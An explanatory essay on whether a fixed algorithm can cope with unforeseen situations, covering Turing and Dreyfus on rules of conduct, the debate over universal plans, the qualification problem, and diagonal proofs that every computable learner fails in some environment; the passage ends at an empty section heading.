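# Can a fixed algorithm handle novel situations, or is trial-and-error learning required?

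## The question, and three distinctions it depends on

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Its environment is whatever receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. Agents regularly meet circumstances that nobody foresaw, and people have long disagreed about what agents need to handle them. Some hold that no fixed procedure can specify what to do in such circumstances, so an agent has to learn by trial and error. Others reply that a correct procedure exists whether or not anyone knows it, and that trial and error is itself a procedure.

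In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) gave an early, simple example of the problem. A driver follows the rule of stopping at a red traffic light and going at a green one, but a fault makes both lights come on together. The driver may decide that it is safest to stop, but this decision may well cause further difficulty later. Turing concluded that it appears to be impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, even those that arise from traffic lights.

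### Turing's argument and his reply

Turing brought up the traffic lights to answer an objection to thinking machines that he called the Argument from Informality of Behaviour. As he reconstructed it, the objection says that people would be no better than machines if they ran their whole lives by fixed rules of conduct, but there are no such rules, so men cannot be machines. Turing accepted that there are no such rules but rejected the inference. He diagnosed an "undistributed middle", the traditional name for a syllogism whose shared term fails to connect the other two. Strictly, the argument as he worded it makes a related mistake called denying the antecedent, which infers "not Q" from "if P then Q" and "not P". The same reasoning would show that cats are not animals, because all dogs are animals and cats are not dogs. The conclusion would follow only with the converse premise, that every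 machine has a complete set of rules of conduct, and the argument does not include it.

Turing suspected that a confusion between two kinds of rule made the argument seem stronger than it was. Rules of conduct are precepts, such as "stop if you see red lights", that a person can act on and be conscious of. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch a man he will squeak". *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) reads the contrast as one between how people ought to behave and how they do behave. If we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, the argument becomes valid, because Turing agreed that any machine obeys such laws. But the premise that there are no such laws is then unsupported. The traffic light example is evidence only against a complete set of rules of conduct. We find laws of behaviour by scientific observation, and no amount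 of failed searching would justify concluding that there are none.

Turing backed this up with a program he wrote for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. An observer could have watched for years without finding the small set of exact rules that produced every answer.

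The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), accepted this answer to the point about norms but objected that "laws of behaviour" is ambiguous. Planets obey physical laws without following rules, since they do not solve differential equations to orbit the sun. The human body presumably obeys physical laws too, and a computer might in principle solve the equations for it. That would not show that a program could use rules to derive a person's response from what the person perceives, such as a remark or a traffic signal.

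Dreyfus was right that Turing's reply leaves something out. It refutes one argument that people cannot be machines, but it does not show that any program would behave well in situations the precepts don't cover, because a law can describe an agent's behavior even when that behavior is bad. The dispute about novel situations concerns a procedure that an agent could run and that would give good results in unforeseen circumstances. Such a procedure is something between a list of precepts and a law of nature.

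One position is that no fixed procedure is enough to handle novel situations. Dreyfus argued for it with the sentence "The idea is in the pen", which people would understand in a conversation about promising authors. He thought a program with rules about what fits into pigpens and fountain pens would have to force the sentence under a rule, guess blindly, or fail first and then revise its rules, while a human listener would simply understand. Current language models also understand the sentence, so the example fails, though the general claim could still be true. The opposing position is that a correct procedure exists even if nobody knows it. A third position is to use trial and error instead of specifying behaviour in advance. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) starts from a premise similar to Turing's, that real environments contain too many scenarios for anyone to design by hand,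 and proposes training agents in systems that never stop generating new challenges. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) looks instead to evolution for a search that finds new objectives as well as new solutions.

Theorists of artificial agents care about the answer because they want designs that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers" (Soares and Fallenstein 2014, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*). They think no amount of testing is enough to ensure this, and they look for a formal understanding of why a design should keep working in situations that weren't tested.

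### Algorithmic, deterministic, learned

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions about an agent as one: whether it is algorithmic, whether it is deterministic, and whether its responses are learned.

An algorithm, or fixed procedure, is a finite set of exact instructions that does not change, though what it stores and does may change as it runs. Turing explained that when a machine learns, its basic rules stay fixed and only lesser rules change, those "claiming only an ephemeral validity". Without this distinction, a learning machine can sound paradoxical, because its rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because statutes are passed and repealed under it.

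An agent is deterministic if it always gives the same output after the same whole history of inputs. It is randomised if it chooses some outputs by chance, with probabilities that its procedure sets. (A die inside the agent counts as part of the agent, so its throws are not inputs.) An algorithm can be either kind, though people often assume that it must be deterministic. Turing described a digital computer "with a random element", which has instructions such as throwing a die and storing the result. The philosopher J. R. Lucas later described our idea of a machine more narrowly, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), as a thing whose construction and incoming stimuli completely determine its behaviour.

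The remaining question concerns the agent's policy, which maps everything the agent has observed so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. Someone may have fixed the response to each situation beforehand, or the agent may arrive at it by trial-and-error learning, which means trying actions, seeing how well they work, and making the successful ones more likely. Turing experimented with a simple "child machine" that learned from rewards and punishments in this way. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined the opposite extreme in 1956, a machine that looks up a stored response to every possible input, including the history so far (described in Copeland's 2004 introduction to Turing's paper).

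An algorithm can learn from results, and even explore, without making random choices. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with two lifts, A and B. It takes A on the first day and B on the second, and from then on takes whichever lift has had the shorter average wait, with ties going to A. It waits 40 seconds for A and 25 for B, so on the third day it takes B again. This time it waits 70 seconds, which raises B's average to 47.5, so on the fourth day it goes back to A. The robot has learned from results, but chance plays no part in its choices, and given the same waits it would do the same again. It also explores, which means taking an action for what it may teach and not because it currently looks best, since it takes B on the second day to find out how long the wait is.

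Now suppose the robot tosses a fair coin every morning instead. Nobody can predict its choice, but it learns nothing. If lift B breaks down for good, the robot will still go there half the time. Rabin's *Probabilistic automata* (1963) gives the general form of such a machine, which has a fixed probability of moving to each next state, given its current state and input. The coin-tossing robot needs two states, "take A" and "take B", and enters each with probability one half, whatever has happened before.

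Both robots are algorithmic, but the theory of computation shows how an agent could fail to be. A question is computable if some algorithm that always finishes can answer it, and Turing proved in 1936 that some definite questions are not computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that all possible programs can be put in a single ordered list, but no algorithm can decide, for every program on it, whether that program will print digits for ever. A robot could therefore have the policy of taking lift A on day *n* if the *n*th program prints digits for ever, and lift B if it does not. This policy is deterministic, since each day has exactly one answer, and it does not depend on how long the robot waits, but no algorithm can carry it out.

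| How the robot chooses a lift | Algorithmic | Deterministic | Learns from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | yes | yes | no |
| Takes the lift with the shorter average wait | yes | yes | yes |
| Tosses a coin | yes | no | no |
| Shorter average wait, but a random lift one day in ten | yes | no | yes |
| Follows the list of programs | no | yes | no |

The claim that an agent must learn therefore doesn't imply that it must be random or something other than an algorithm. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books made the same point, that programs which generate strategies and see which ones work are as determinate as any others. The encyclopedia's entry on Turing objects to the current use of "nonalgorithmic" for computer operations that nobody explicitly planned. Turing's own proposals for trainable networks and evolutionary search were proposals for programs.

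The machine with the stored responses could, with a large enough table, copy the waiting-time robot exactly over a limited number of days, if waits were in whole seconds up to some maximum. The difference is that the table's author had to write down a response to every possible run of waits, whereas the averaging rule's author did not need to consider any of them.

### What "nondeterministic" can mean

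The claim that an agent needs *nondeterministic* trial and error depends on what "nondeterministic" means. The obvious meaning is random choice, as with the coin. Turing remarked that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π produces a similar effect.

Computer scientists use the word differently. NIST, the American standards institute, defines a nondeterministic algorithm as a conceptual algorithm that sometimes has more than one allowed step and always takes the right or best one. NIST adds that such an algorithm is not random. A delivery robot of this kind would turn down the correct corridor at every unmarked junction. Nobody builds such machines; theorists use them for analysis. A deterministic computer with unlimited parallel processors could do the same work by starting a new process for every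 allowed step and returning the result of one that succeeds. Advocates of trial and error cannot have this sense in mind, because a machine that always takes the right step has no errors to learn from.

Physical indeterminism is the claim that the universe's laws and present state do not fix what happens next. Turing took it seriously in a 1951 radio talk. He said that a computer can imitate a brain only if the brain's behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out such predictions. But indeterminism applies equally to people and machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, if the world is deterministic, there are rules for what both will do, even if nobody can write them down. If it is not, there are no such rules for either, because a program can draw on the same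 undetermined processes. Physical indeterminism also does not settle how an agent chooses, since a robot in an indeterministic universe may still keep rigidly to a timetable.

### Three grades of novelty

A situation is novel only by comparison with something, and the useful comparison here is with the agent's model of the world. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) gives the example of a system whose model sets the maximum range of missiles at 50 km, and which then meets one that travels 51 km. This is technically a novelty, but it would most likely make no difference to the system.

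An unseen case is a situation the agent has not met but its model allows for. The delivery robot has a map on which any door may be open or shut, and one morning it finds both doors on its usual route shut for the first time. The combination is new, but the map covers it, so the robot can plan a way round. There may be an enormous number of such cases, but *Causality in the human niche* (2025) warns against confusing that with open-endedness, since closed systems can be complex too. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, go further and argue that any theory that generates novelties from defined worlds and a list of possible changes to them still describes a closed world.

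In an unmodelled case, none of the agent's hypotheses describes the situation correctly. For example, the cleaners try a new wax on the corridor floor, and the robot's wheels begin to slip. The robot can represent distances and wheel turns, but under every hypothesis it has, each turn moves it a fixed distance, which is no longer true. SAIL-ON, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, defined novelty at about this level. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that the programme's definition covers situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world.

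An undescribed case is one that the agent or its designer lacks the concepts to state. Suppose the delivery robot's vocabulary covers only doors, lifts, people and parcels, and a tenant asks it to keep a parcel secret until a birthday party. No combination of those terms expresses the request. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) comes close to this case by formally defining novelty to include entities and predicates unknown to the agent, so that the agent can still produce a plan but the plan fails when the agent carries it out. The delivery robot's designer does know what a secret is. When the designer also lacks the concept, we can give examples only in hindsight. An engineer in 1850, for instance, could not have asked what a delivery cart should do when another transmitter drowns out its radio signal.

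A higher grade of novelty does not always make a fixed rule perform worse. Boult and colleagues tested agents on CartPole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their agent simulated both pushes and chose the one with the better predicted result. It never learned, and its simulation kept the same values for gravity, pole length and push force even when the experimenters changed the real ones. These were unmodelled cases by the definition above, and the experimenters measured how the agent's predictions worsened as the real push force moved further from the simulated one. Its performance still held up under reasonable changes and collapsed only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past the permitted angle.

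In some situations, learning from experience does not help. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a choice between two levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives the reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks both probabilities afresh at every step. This is Knightian uncertainty, in which an agent knows what may happen but has no basis for assigning odds. An agent that maximises its worst case pulls the second lever, because its probability of reward is at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It keeps pulling the second lever even if the first has done better so far, because the mechanism may be raising the first lever's probability only to lower it once the agent switches. Someone prepared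 to assume that the mechanism is not hostile could reasonably choose differently, but past rewards cannot justify that assumption.

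## Why a table of situations and responses runs out

The simplest kind of fixed procedure is a table of stored responses, like the one in the machine that Shannon and McCarthy imagined. In the late 1980s, computer scientists argued over whether robots could work this way, after Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans." In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg defined a universal plan as a function from possible situations to primitive actions, which are actions the agent can carry out immediately, such as closing a gripper. Thinking about what to do doesn't count as a primitive action, because otherwise every entry in the table could be "think about it and decide."

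Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation has a universal plan in this sense, even if nobody has written it down. Ginsberg asked whether it is practical to give the agent the whole plan explicitly, instead of a method for working out each response as needed.

Schoppers had good reasons for wanting the explicit version. Planning programs at the time took a starting situation and a goal, and searched for a sequence of actions connecting them. Kaelbling (1988) pointed out in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* that this search takes time a robot often doesn't have, and requires the planner to know the effects of every action in advance. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) gave his planner only a goal, and it worked out reactions for all the situations it could anticipate.

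His test problem was a robot arm that has to stack block A on B and B on C while a baby knocks down the robot's towers, snatches blocks from its hand and throws them at it. A fixed sequence of moves would fail the first time the baby interfered. A robot with a universal plan reads its sensors again and reacts to whatever it finds.

A later patent by Schoppers, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, describes how this works. To put A on B, the robot has to lower its gripper while B is clear and the gripper is over B, holding A. Each of these conditions has its own smaller plan to achieve it. At every moment the robot works down this tree of goals until it reaches conditions that are already true, then takes an action they permit. Separate rules set the order, so that B goes onto C before A goes onto B. Schoppers's plans therefore served the same purpose as a table but were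 never literal tables.

### How big the table gets

Suppose the delivery robot describes its surroundings with 50 yes-or-no features, such as whether a particular door is open. Each feature doubles the number of combinations, so the table needs 2^50 entries, or about 1.1 × 10^15. At one byte per entry, a data centre could store the resulting 1.1 petabytes, but a person choosing one response per second would need about 36 million years to fill in the table. If the right response also depends on the previous observation, the number of entries rises to 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. With 300 features and no history, the table needs about 2 × 10^90 entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

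Some enormous tables have short descriptions. If the robot should stop whenever one particular sensor detects smoke and otherwise carry on, a single line replaces all 10^15 entries. Ginsberg argued, by counting, that most tables have no short description.

He imagined storing the plan as a circuit of gates, each with two yes-or-no inputs and one output. Such a gate can be any of 16 types. If the robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and *a* actuators that can each be on or off, there are 2^n situations and 2^a possible responses to each, so the number of universal plans is

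(2^a)^(2^n).

To describe a circuit with *g* gates, we choose a type for each gate and then a source for each of the 2*g* gate inputs and each of the *a* actuators. Every source is either a gate or a sensor, so the number of circuits is at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a).

A circuit expresses only one plan. If there are fewer circuits of a given size than plans, some plans need larger circuits.

With three sensors and one actuator, there are only 256 plans. With 50 sensors, there are 2^(2^50), and plans outnumber circuits until the circuits have about 12 trillion gates. Circuits with half that many gates can express fewer than one plan in 2^(5 × 10^14). Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates needed generally grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Settling for approximately correct actions would not help much, because the same count applies to a circuit that decides only whether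 to act.

The proof assumes that the sensors are independent, so that every combination of readings is a possible situation, and that the present readings are enough to determine the right action. It also concerns arbitrary plans, so applying it to robots requires the further assumption that the plans people want are about as irregular as plans picked at random. Ginsberg did not claim to have proved this last assumption. He acknowledged that a useful plan might be far smaller than average, but said that Schoppers had yet to show that real plans would be, and gave examples suggesting that they wouldn't.

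One example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! (362,880) situations. Another was chess, where moving one piece by a single square can completely change which move is best. He also reconsidered the baby. If it kept moving the first block while he fetched the second, he might carry both at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on many details, including whose baby it was, since he could discipline his own more effectively.

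This last example is less damaging than it looks, because in the patent's version of the problem the robot may not touch the baby and cannot keep anything out of the baby's reach, which rules out most of Ginsberg's ideas. But it does show how much the designer of a compact plan has already decided about what the robot may do and what it needs to notice.

### The replies from Chapman and Schoppers

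David Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument would rule out any computation with many inputs, including vision, because images have so many pixels. Vision is possible because images have regularities that a system can exploit. Chapman expected to find similar regularities in the relationship between what an agent perceives and what it should do.

Chapman backed this up with Blockhead, a program he wrote in one day. It solved a more general version of the fruitcake problem, which was to copy any stack of blocks it was shown. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 possible arrangements, and its control circuit had 152 gates.

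Blockhead gets its information through a few movable markers, each pointing to a place in the scene. It puts the first marker on the bottom block of the stack to copy and reads that block's label. It puts a second marker on another block with the same label and moves a third to the top of whatever is piled on that block. Blockhead then moves the pile onto the table one block at a time, without checking what the blocks are, and adds the freed block to the new stack. It moves the first marker up one place and repeats the routine until that marker reaches empty space. Nearly all of the 10^56 arrangements differ only in ways that don't affect these steps.

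The figure of 152 gates somewhat understates what Blockhead needed, because it leaves out the visual system. That system did much of the processing, and it read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of from an image. Ginsberg had already complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem, by Nils Nilsson, relied on sensors invented for the purpose, including one that reported how much of the word was complete. This complaint applies less to Blockhead because, according to Chapman, everything in its visual system except label reading could be used for other tasks.

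The task was also easy. According to *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, finding some plan for rearranging blocks is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also provide fast methods for many other problems that have no known ones. Still, Blockhead solved the fruitcake problem, which Ginsberg had chosen himself.

Blockhead did so without being a universal plan, because its markers stay in place from one step to the next, so it can see the same blocks twice and act differently. Chapman answered the example by replacing the table with a short program that has a memory.

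Schoppers (1989) defended something closer to the original proposal. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* describes universal plans as caches, which store answers that the agent would otherwise have to work out again. They use more space to save time. He thought both extremes, storing everything and working everything out afresh, were undesirable.

Schoppers answered the counting argument more directly in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994). He rejected the assumption of independent sensors and compared the number of situations with the size of actual plans. With *N* blocks there are roughly *N*^*N* situations, but his plans grew only as *N*^3. Going from 9 blocks to 18 therefore multiplies the number of situations by about 10^14 and the size of the plan by about eight. The plans grow more slowly because their rules use variables. A rule such as "to clear block *x*, remove whatever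 is on *x*" covers every block.

Chapman and Schoppers were right that the counting argument does not establish how large a useful plan has to be. Ginsberg had relied on a similar point. He noticed that a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so his count might seem to rule out planning programs too. He answered that people manage to figure out what to do, and that a program might do the same as long as the environment behaves predictably. Chapman quoted this answer in reply, since predictable environments help compact plans as well.

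But neither reply saved the idea of listing a response to every situation. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) thought that he, Chapman and Schoppers all accepted a distinction between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning. He objected to preparing for every possible contingency, but had never objected to preparing for every reasonably likely one.

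A later result in chess partly contradicts him. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to choose a move from the current position without searching ahead, and it played online blitz at grandmaster level. Chess has more than 10^40 legal positions, so the network is an extremely compact plan, but it is approximate and still makes mistakes.

Results in complexity theory suggest a general limit on compression. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström (1996) considered plans that are guaranteed to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. A large enough table can do this quickly by checking each feature once. A planning program of constant size can do it by working out the shortest route to the goal, taking one step and starting again, but it may need an impractical amount of time. They proved that some planning problems have no plan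 that is both small and fast, unless the "polynomial hierarchy", a series of increasingly hard classes of problems, collapses to one of its lower levels. Complexity theorists widely believe that it does not.

The proof turns logical formulas into planning problems whose goal is reachable exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A small, fast plan could then be used to determine quickly whether each formula of a given length can be satisfied. This is true however the plan is found, so a designer with unlimited foresight would face the same limit.

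The constant-size planner has to find the *shortest* route because an agent that keeps replanning might otherwise never reach its goal. Suppose a robot has to switch on a lamp. When the door is open, it plans to close the door and then switch on the lamp. When the door is closed, it plans to open the door and then switch on the lamp. Either plan would work if the robot carried it out, but if it makes a new plan after every step, it will open and close the door forever.

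Random choice can help. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström proved in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000) that small, fast randomised plans exist for one restricted but still difficult class of problems. When they tested a randomised planner against a deterministic one, neither was consistently faster.

### Why better rules do not remove the difficulty

A compact plan handles unseen cases well, because its rules cover combinations of features that nobody considered individually. It does worse when something outside those features matters. Suppose someone spills glue on the table and block A sticks to it. The robot's sensor readings show that A is clear and the gripper is empty, so the robot follows the plan, grips A and tries to lift it. The lift fails, the readings stay the same, and the robot tries again.

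We could add "unless the block is stuck" to the rule, but the block might also be too heavy or too greasy, or the gripper might be broken. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which works only if the boat has oars, the oars are unbroken, they fit the rowlocks, and so on. However many conditions we write down, someone can think of another. Turing's faulty traffic lights are this kind of exception to a rule most drivers would have thought complete.

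The qualification problem is that the next exception to a rule may depend on something the list leaves out. This is separate from the problem of size, since a thousand exceptions that simply cancel an action take a thousand lines to write, not one for each of their 2^1000 combinations. The possibility of an unlisted exception is enough to make a complete list impossible in practice, even if everything, including the uses of an object, could be listed in principle.

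McCarthy himself stopped trying to complete the list. His method, circumscription, lets a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless its facts imply otherwise. The rule stays short, and the program withdraws its conclusion if a leak is added to those facts. However, it will sometimes set out in a leaking boat, so it also needs a way to cope when its assumption is false.

Schoppers's robots have part of this ability, because they check the results of their actions instead of trusting predictions. Schoppers wrote in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989) that universal plans make no assumptions about the future. These plans do make assumptions about which features matter, so the robot keeps pulling at the glued block. A program that switched to another method after three failed attempts would escape the loop. So would one that lowered its estimate of how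 well lifting works after each failure. Either program could be a few lines long and would not need to mention glue. The qualification problem rules out a complete list of exceptions, but an agent can often recover from an unlisted one.

Dreyfus thought rules had a more basic problem than missing exceptions. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that some of the information people use cannot be programmed, and warned that attempts to program it would lead to infinite progressions, infinite regresses and circles. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein to apply the regress argument to rules themselves. A rule is appropriate only in certain contexts, so an agent needs another rule to recognise those contexts. If that rule also needs a rule for applying it, and so on, the agent needs infinitely many rules.

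Suppose the delivery robot has to let people out of a lift before it enters, so it needs to know who is getting out. Someone standing near the door and facing outwards is probably leaving, but may be holding the door for the robot. A rule about hands on doors would help, but it would fail when somebody leans on the door while talking on the phone.

Dreyfus recognised that the regress must stop somewhere, because people do act. He thought people stop at whatever the practical situation demands, whereas a computer has to stop at data whose meaning is fixed regardless of context. He doubted that such data could ever produce an understanding of an ordinary human situation.

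The regress fails as a logical argument against programs, because a computer needs no further rule to carry out an instruction. Its circuits carry it out, just as one of Ginsberg's gates produces its output without a rule for interpreting its inputs. It could still be that no finite program can get from pixels or letters to the facts that matter, such as who is leaving the lift. Dreyfus had good evidence that people could not write such a program by hand as a set of explicit rules about contexts, but a program can also acquire the ability through training. When a language model correctly interprets Dreyfus's sentence about the idea in the pen, it performs a fixed series of arithmetical operations on numbers set by training, and nobody had to write a rule for recognising conversations about authors.

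## The proof that every computable learner fails somewhere

Dreyfus's argument against hand-written rules does not apply to a program that learns, because nobody has to foresee the situations it will meet. But a stronger argument applies to learning programs too. For every learning algorithm, another algorithm can produce an environment in which the learner is wrong at every step.

The proof uses a simple task in which an environment produces an endless sequence of bits and an agent guesses each bit before seeing it. A predictor is an algorithm that takes any finite string of bits, always finishes, and outputs a guess at the next bit. It can learn in any way its designer likes, since its input is the whole history. Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on that sequence.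 A sequence is computable if some program prints it, bit by bit, forever.

### Doing the opposite

The following sequence defeats a given predictor. Its first bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess on the empty string, and each later bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess on all the bits before it.

Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. The first five steps are:

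| Step | Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence alternates forever, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. The sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running a copy of the predictor and flipping each answer. Each bit takes a finite time to produce, since the predictor always finishes. The environment doesn't have to observe or react to the predictor, since someone could print the first million bits before switching the predictor on.

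Other predictors do well on this sequence. For example, one that first guesses 0, then always guesses the opposite of the last bit, makes only one mistake. The sequence that defeats this predictor is 1, 1, 1 and so on, which the majority predictor learns after one mistake. The proof therefore constructs a sequence to defeat each given predictor, but no single computable sequence can defeat them all. As Legg points out, we can turn the program that prints a sequence into a predictor that gets every bit right. The predictor counts the bits so far, runs the program until it has printed one more, and outputs that bit.

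Any single failure is also easy to repair. We could give the majority predictor a rule to predict alternation as long as the data have alternated from the start. It would then learn the alternating sequence and everything it could learn before. But the repaired predictor has its own opposite sequence, so it needs another repair, and so on. A program could make these repairs automatically, but the predictor and its repair routine together form one fixed predictor, which also has an opposite sequence.

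The same construction works against agents that learn by trial and error. The delivery robot from earlier tries lift A, then lift B, and from then on takes the one with the shorter average wait, with ties going to A. Suppose the lift controller runs a copy of the robot's program to predict which lift it will choose. Every morning the controller sends that lift to the top floor, which means a wait of 60 seconds, and keeps the other on the ground floor. The robot waits 60 seconds for A on the first day and 60 for B on the second. The averages are tied, so it takes A on the third day and waits another 60 seconds. The averages stay tied, so it takes A every day from then on, while B stands open on the ground floor. A robot that always took B would have waited only once, on the second day. Making the first robot try B again every tenth day would not help, because the controller would run the new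 program and send B up on those days.

A predictor that has done well so far can still fail later. Suppose it has guessed 100 bits in a row correctly. If the next 201 bits are all the opposite of its guesses, its success rate falls to 100 out of 301, which is below a third. Gordon Belot uses this idea in *Mechanical Turkeys* to show that the computable sequences on which any given predictor does better than chance form a small set. The set is small in the technical sense that, however a rival starts or continues a sequence, an algorithm can keep adding bits that lower the success rate again, and so keep the sequence out of the set. Smallness in this sense is not a measure of probability, and a small set can still contain every sequence that anyone will ever meet.

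### Putnam's argument against Carnap

The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Rudolf Carnap had been trying to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, first published in 1963, Putnam argued that no such definition could do as well as a reasonably good judge of evidence does without one.

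Tom Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements. If the data follow a computable pattern, the method should eventually give the correct next item a probability above one half, and keep doing so. The method should also be computable. No method can meet both requirements, because an algorithm can calculate the probability a computable method gives to each possible next item and then choose one whose probability is no more than one half.

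Putnam thought a good method should detect patterns such as a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate account of those methods had to allow for it. Carnap replied that no physicist would take the prime number law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it.

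Carnap's position is consistent. If the laws are deterministic, an algorithm can list them all and always use the first one that fits the data. It will learn every sequence that obeys such a law, so its opposite sequence will not obey one. But accepting Carnap's position means giving up on a universal method, which is what Putnam was arguing about. Some opposite sequences are also less odd than the prime number law. The alternating sequence that defeats the majority predictor obeys one of Carnap's laws, since each bit depends only on the one before.

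Putnam thought a different method could meet both requirements. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and the method uses the earliest proposal that the data have not yet contradicted. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually adopt and keep it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, replies that whether the method meets both requirements depends on where the proposals come from.

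If an algorithm supplies the proposals, it has to list every computable sequence, which is impossible. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) gives the standard proof, a diagonal argument, shown here for sequences of bits. If an algorithm could produce such a list, another could take the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on, and flip them all. The resulting sequence would be computable but would differ from every sequence on the list. If the proposals instead come from something no algorithm can imitate, such as human creativity, Carnap's method could use the same proposals and would do just as well.

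Sterkenburg is right that this makes Putnam's argument more general, since it applies to any method, not just those that use probabilities. It also makes it harder to argue that people escape the proof by inventing new hypotheses, because they would eventually have to invent every computable hypothesis, not just many good ones. No algorithm can do that, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether people do.

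Dropping the second requirement makes a universal method possible. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) discusses Ray Solomonoff's proposal, which combines the weighted predictions of infinitely many hypotheses. Its predictions converge to the truth on every computable sequence, but no algorithm can compute them. An algorithm can approximate them, revising its answer as it goes, but anyone who uses the method has to stop eventually and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on its own opposite sequence.

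Putnam also wanted the method to use a language rich enough for science, which would have to include arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that in the best-known framework of this kind, the probabilities cannot even be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. The framework gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0, so a formula of arithmetic that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists. The paper also describes a weaker framework, based on what can be proved instead of what is true, in which definable probabilities exist but are still not computable.

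### Programs that sometimes give no answer

The proof requires a predictor that always finishes. If the predictor runs forever on some string, it makes no guess, so the construction cannot choose the opposite bit. Belot describes a 1975 program by Podnieks that takes advantage of this. An algorithm can list all programs, as long as the list includes those that never finish. After *n* bits, Podnieks's program runs the ones numbered up to log₂ *n* in parallel. It waits until one of them outputs all the data so far plus one more bit, then guesses that bit.

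Every wrong guess rules out one program for good, so there can be only about 20 wrong guesses in the first million bits. The error rate falls to zero on any computable sequence. But the learner may give no answer until its search includes a program that prints the sequence. If the first such program is number 30, that could take a billion bits. An agent that has to act cannot wait indefinitely. If its designer adds a deadline and a default guess, it always gives an answer, so the original proof applies. Belot shows that even without a deadline, no computable learner eventually stops making mistakes on every computable sequence.

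### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a more demanding task than prediction. The learner receives the values of a function one after another, *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on, and after each value it has to output a program that might compute the function. It identifies the function "in the limit" if it eventually outputs a correct program and never changes its answer again. It doesn't need to detect when it has reached its final answer.

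Gold proved that no computable learner can identify every computable function. Suppose one could, and that it has named program *P* after seeing some finite string of 0s and 1s. The string could continue with 0s forever or with 1s forever. Both continuations give computable functions, and *P* cannot be correct for both, so on at least one of them the learner must eventually name a different program. An algorithm can try longer and longer runs of 0s and of 1s until it finds one that makes the learner change its answer, then add that run to the string and start again. The resulting function is computable, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often, so it never identifies the function.

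A learner that was not computable could succeed by going through a complete list of the programs that always finish and naming the first one that fits the data so far. Each wrong program before the correct one would eventually conflict with the data, so the learner would change its answer only finitely often. According to Zeugmann and Zilles, Putnam informally anticipated several of the early results in this field.

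### How complex a predictor has to be

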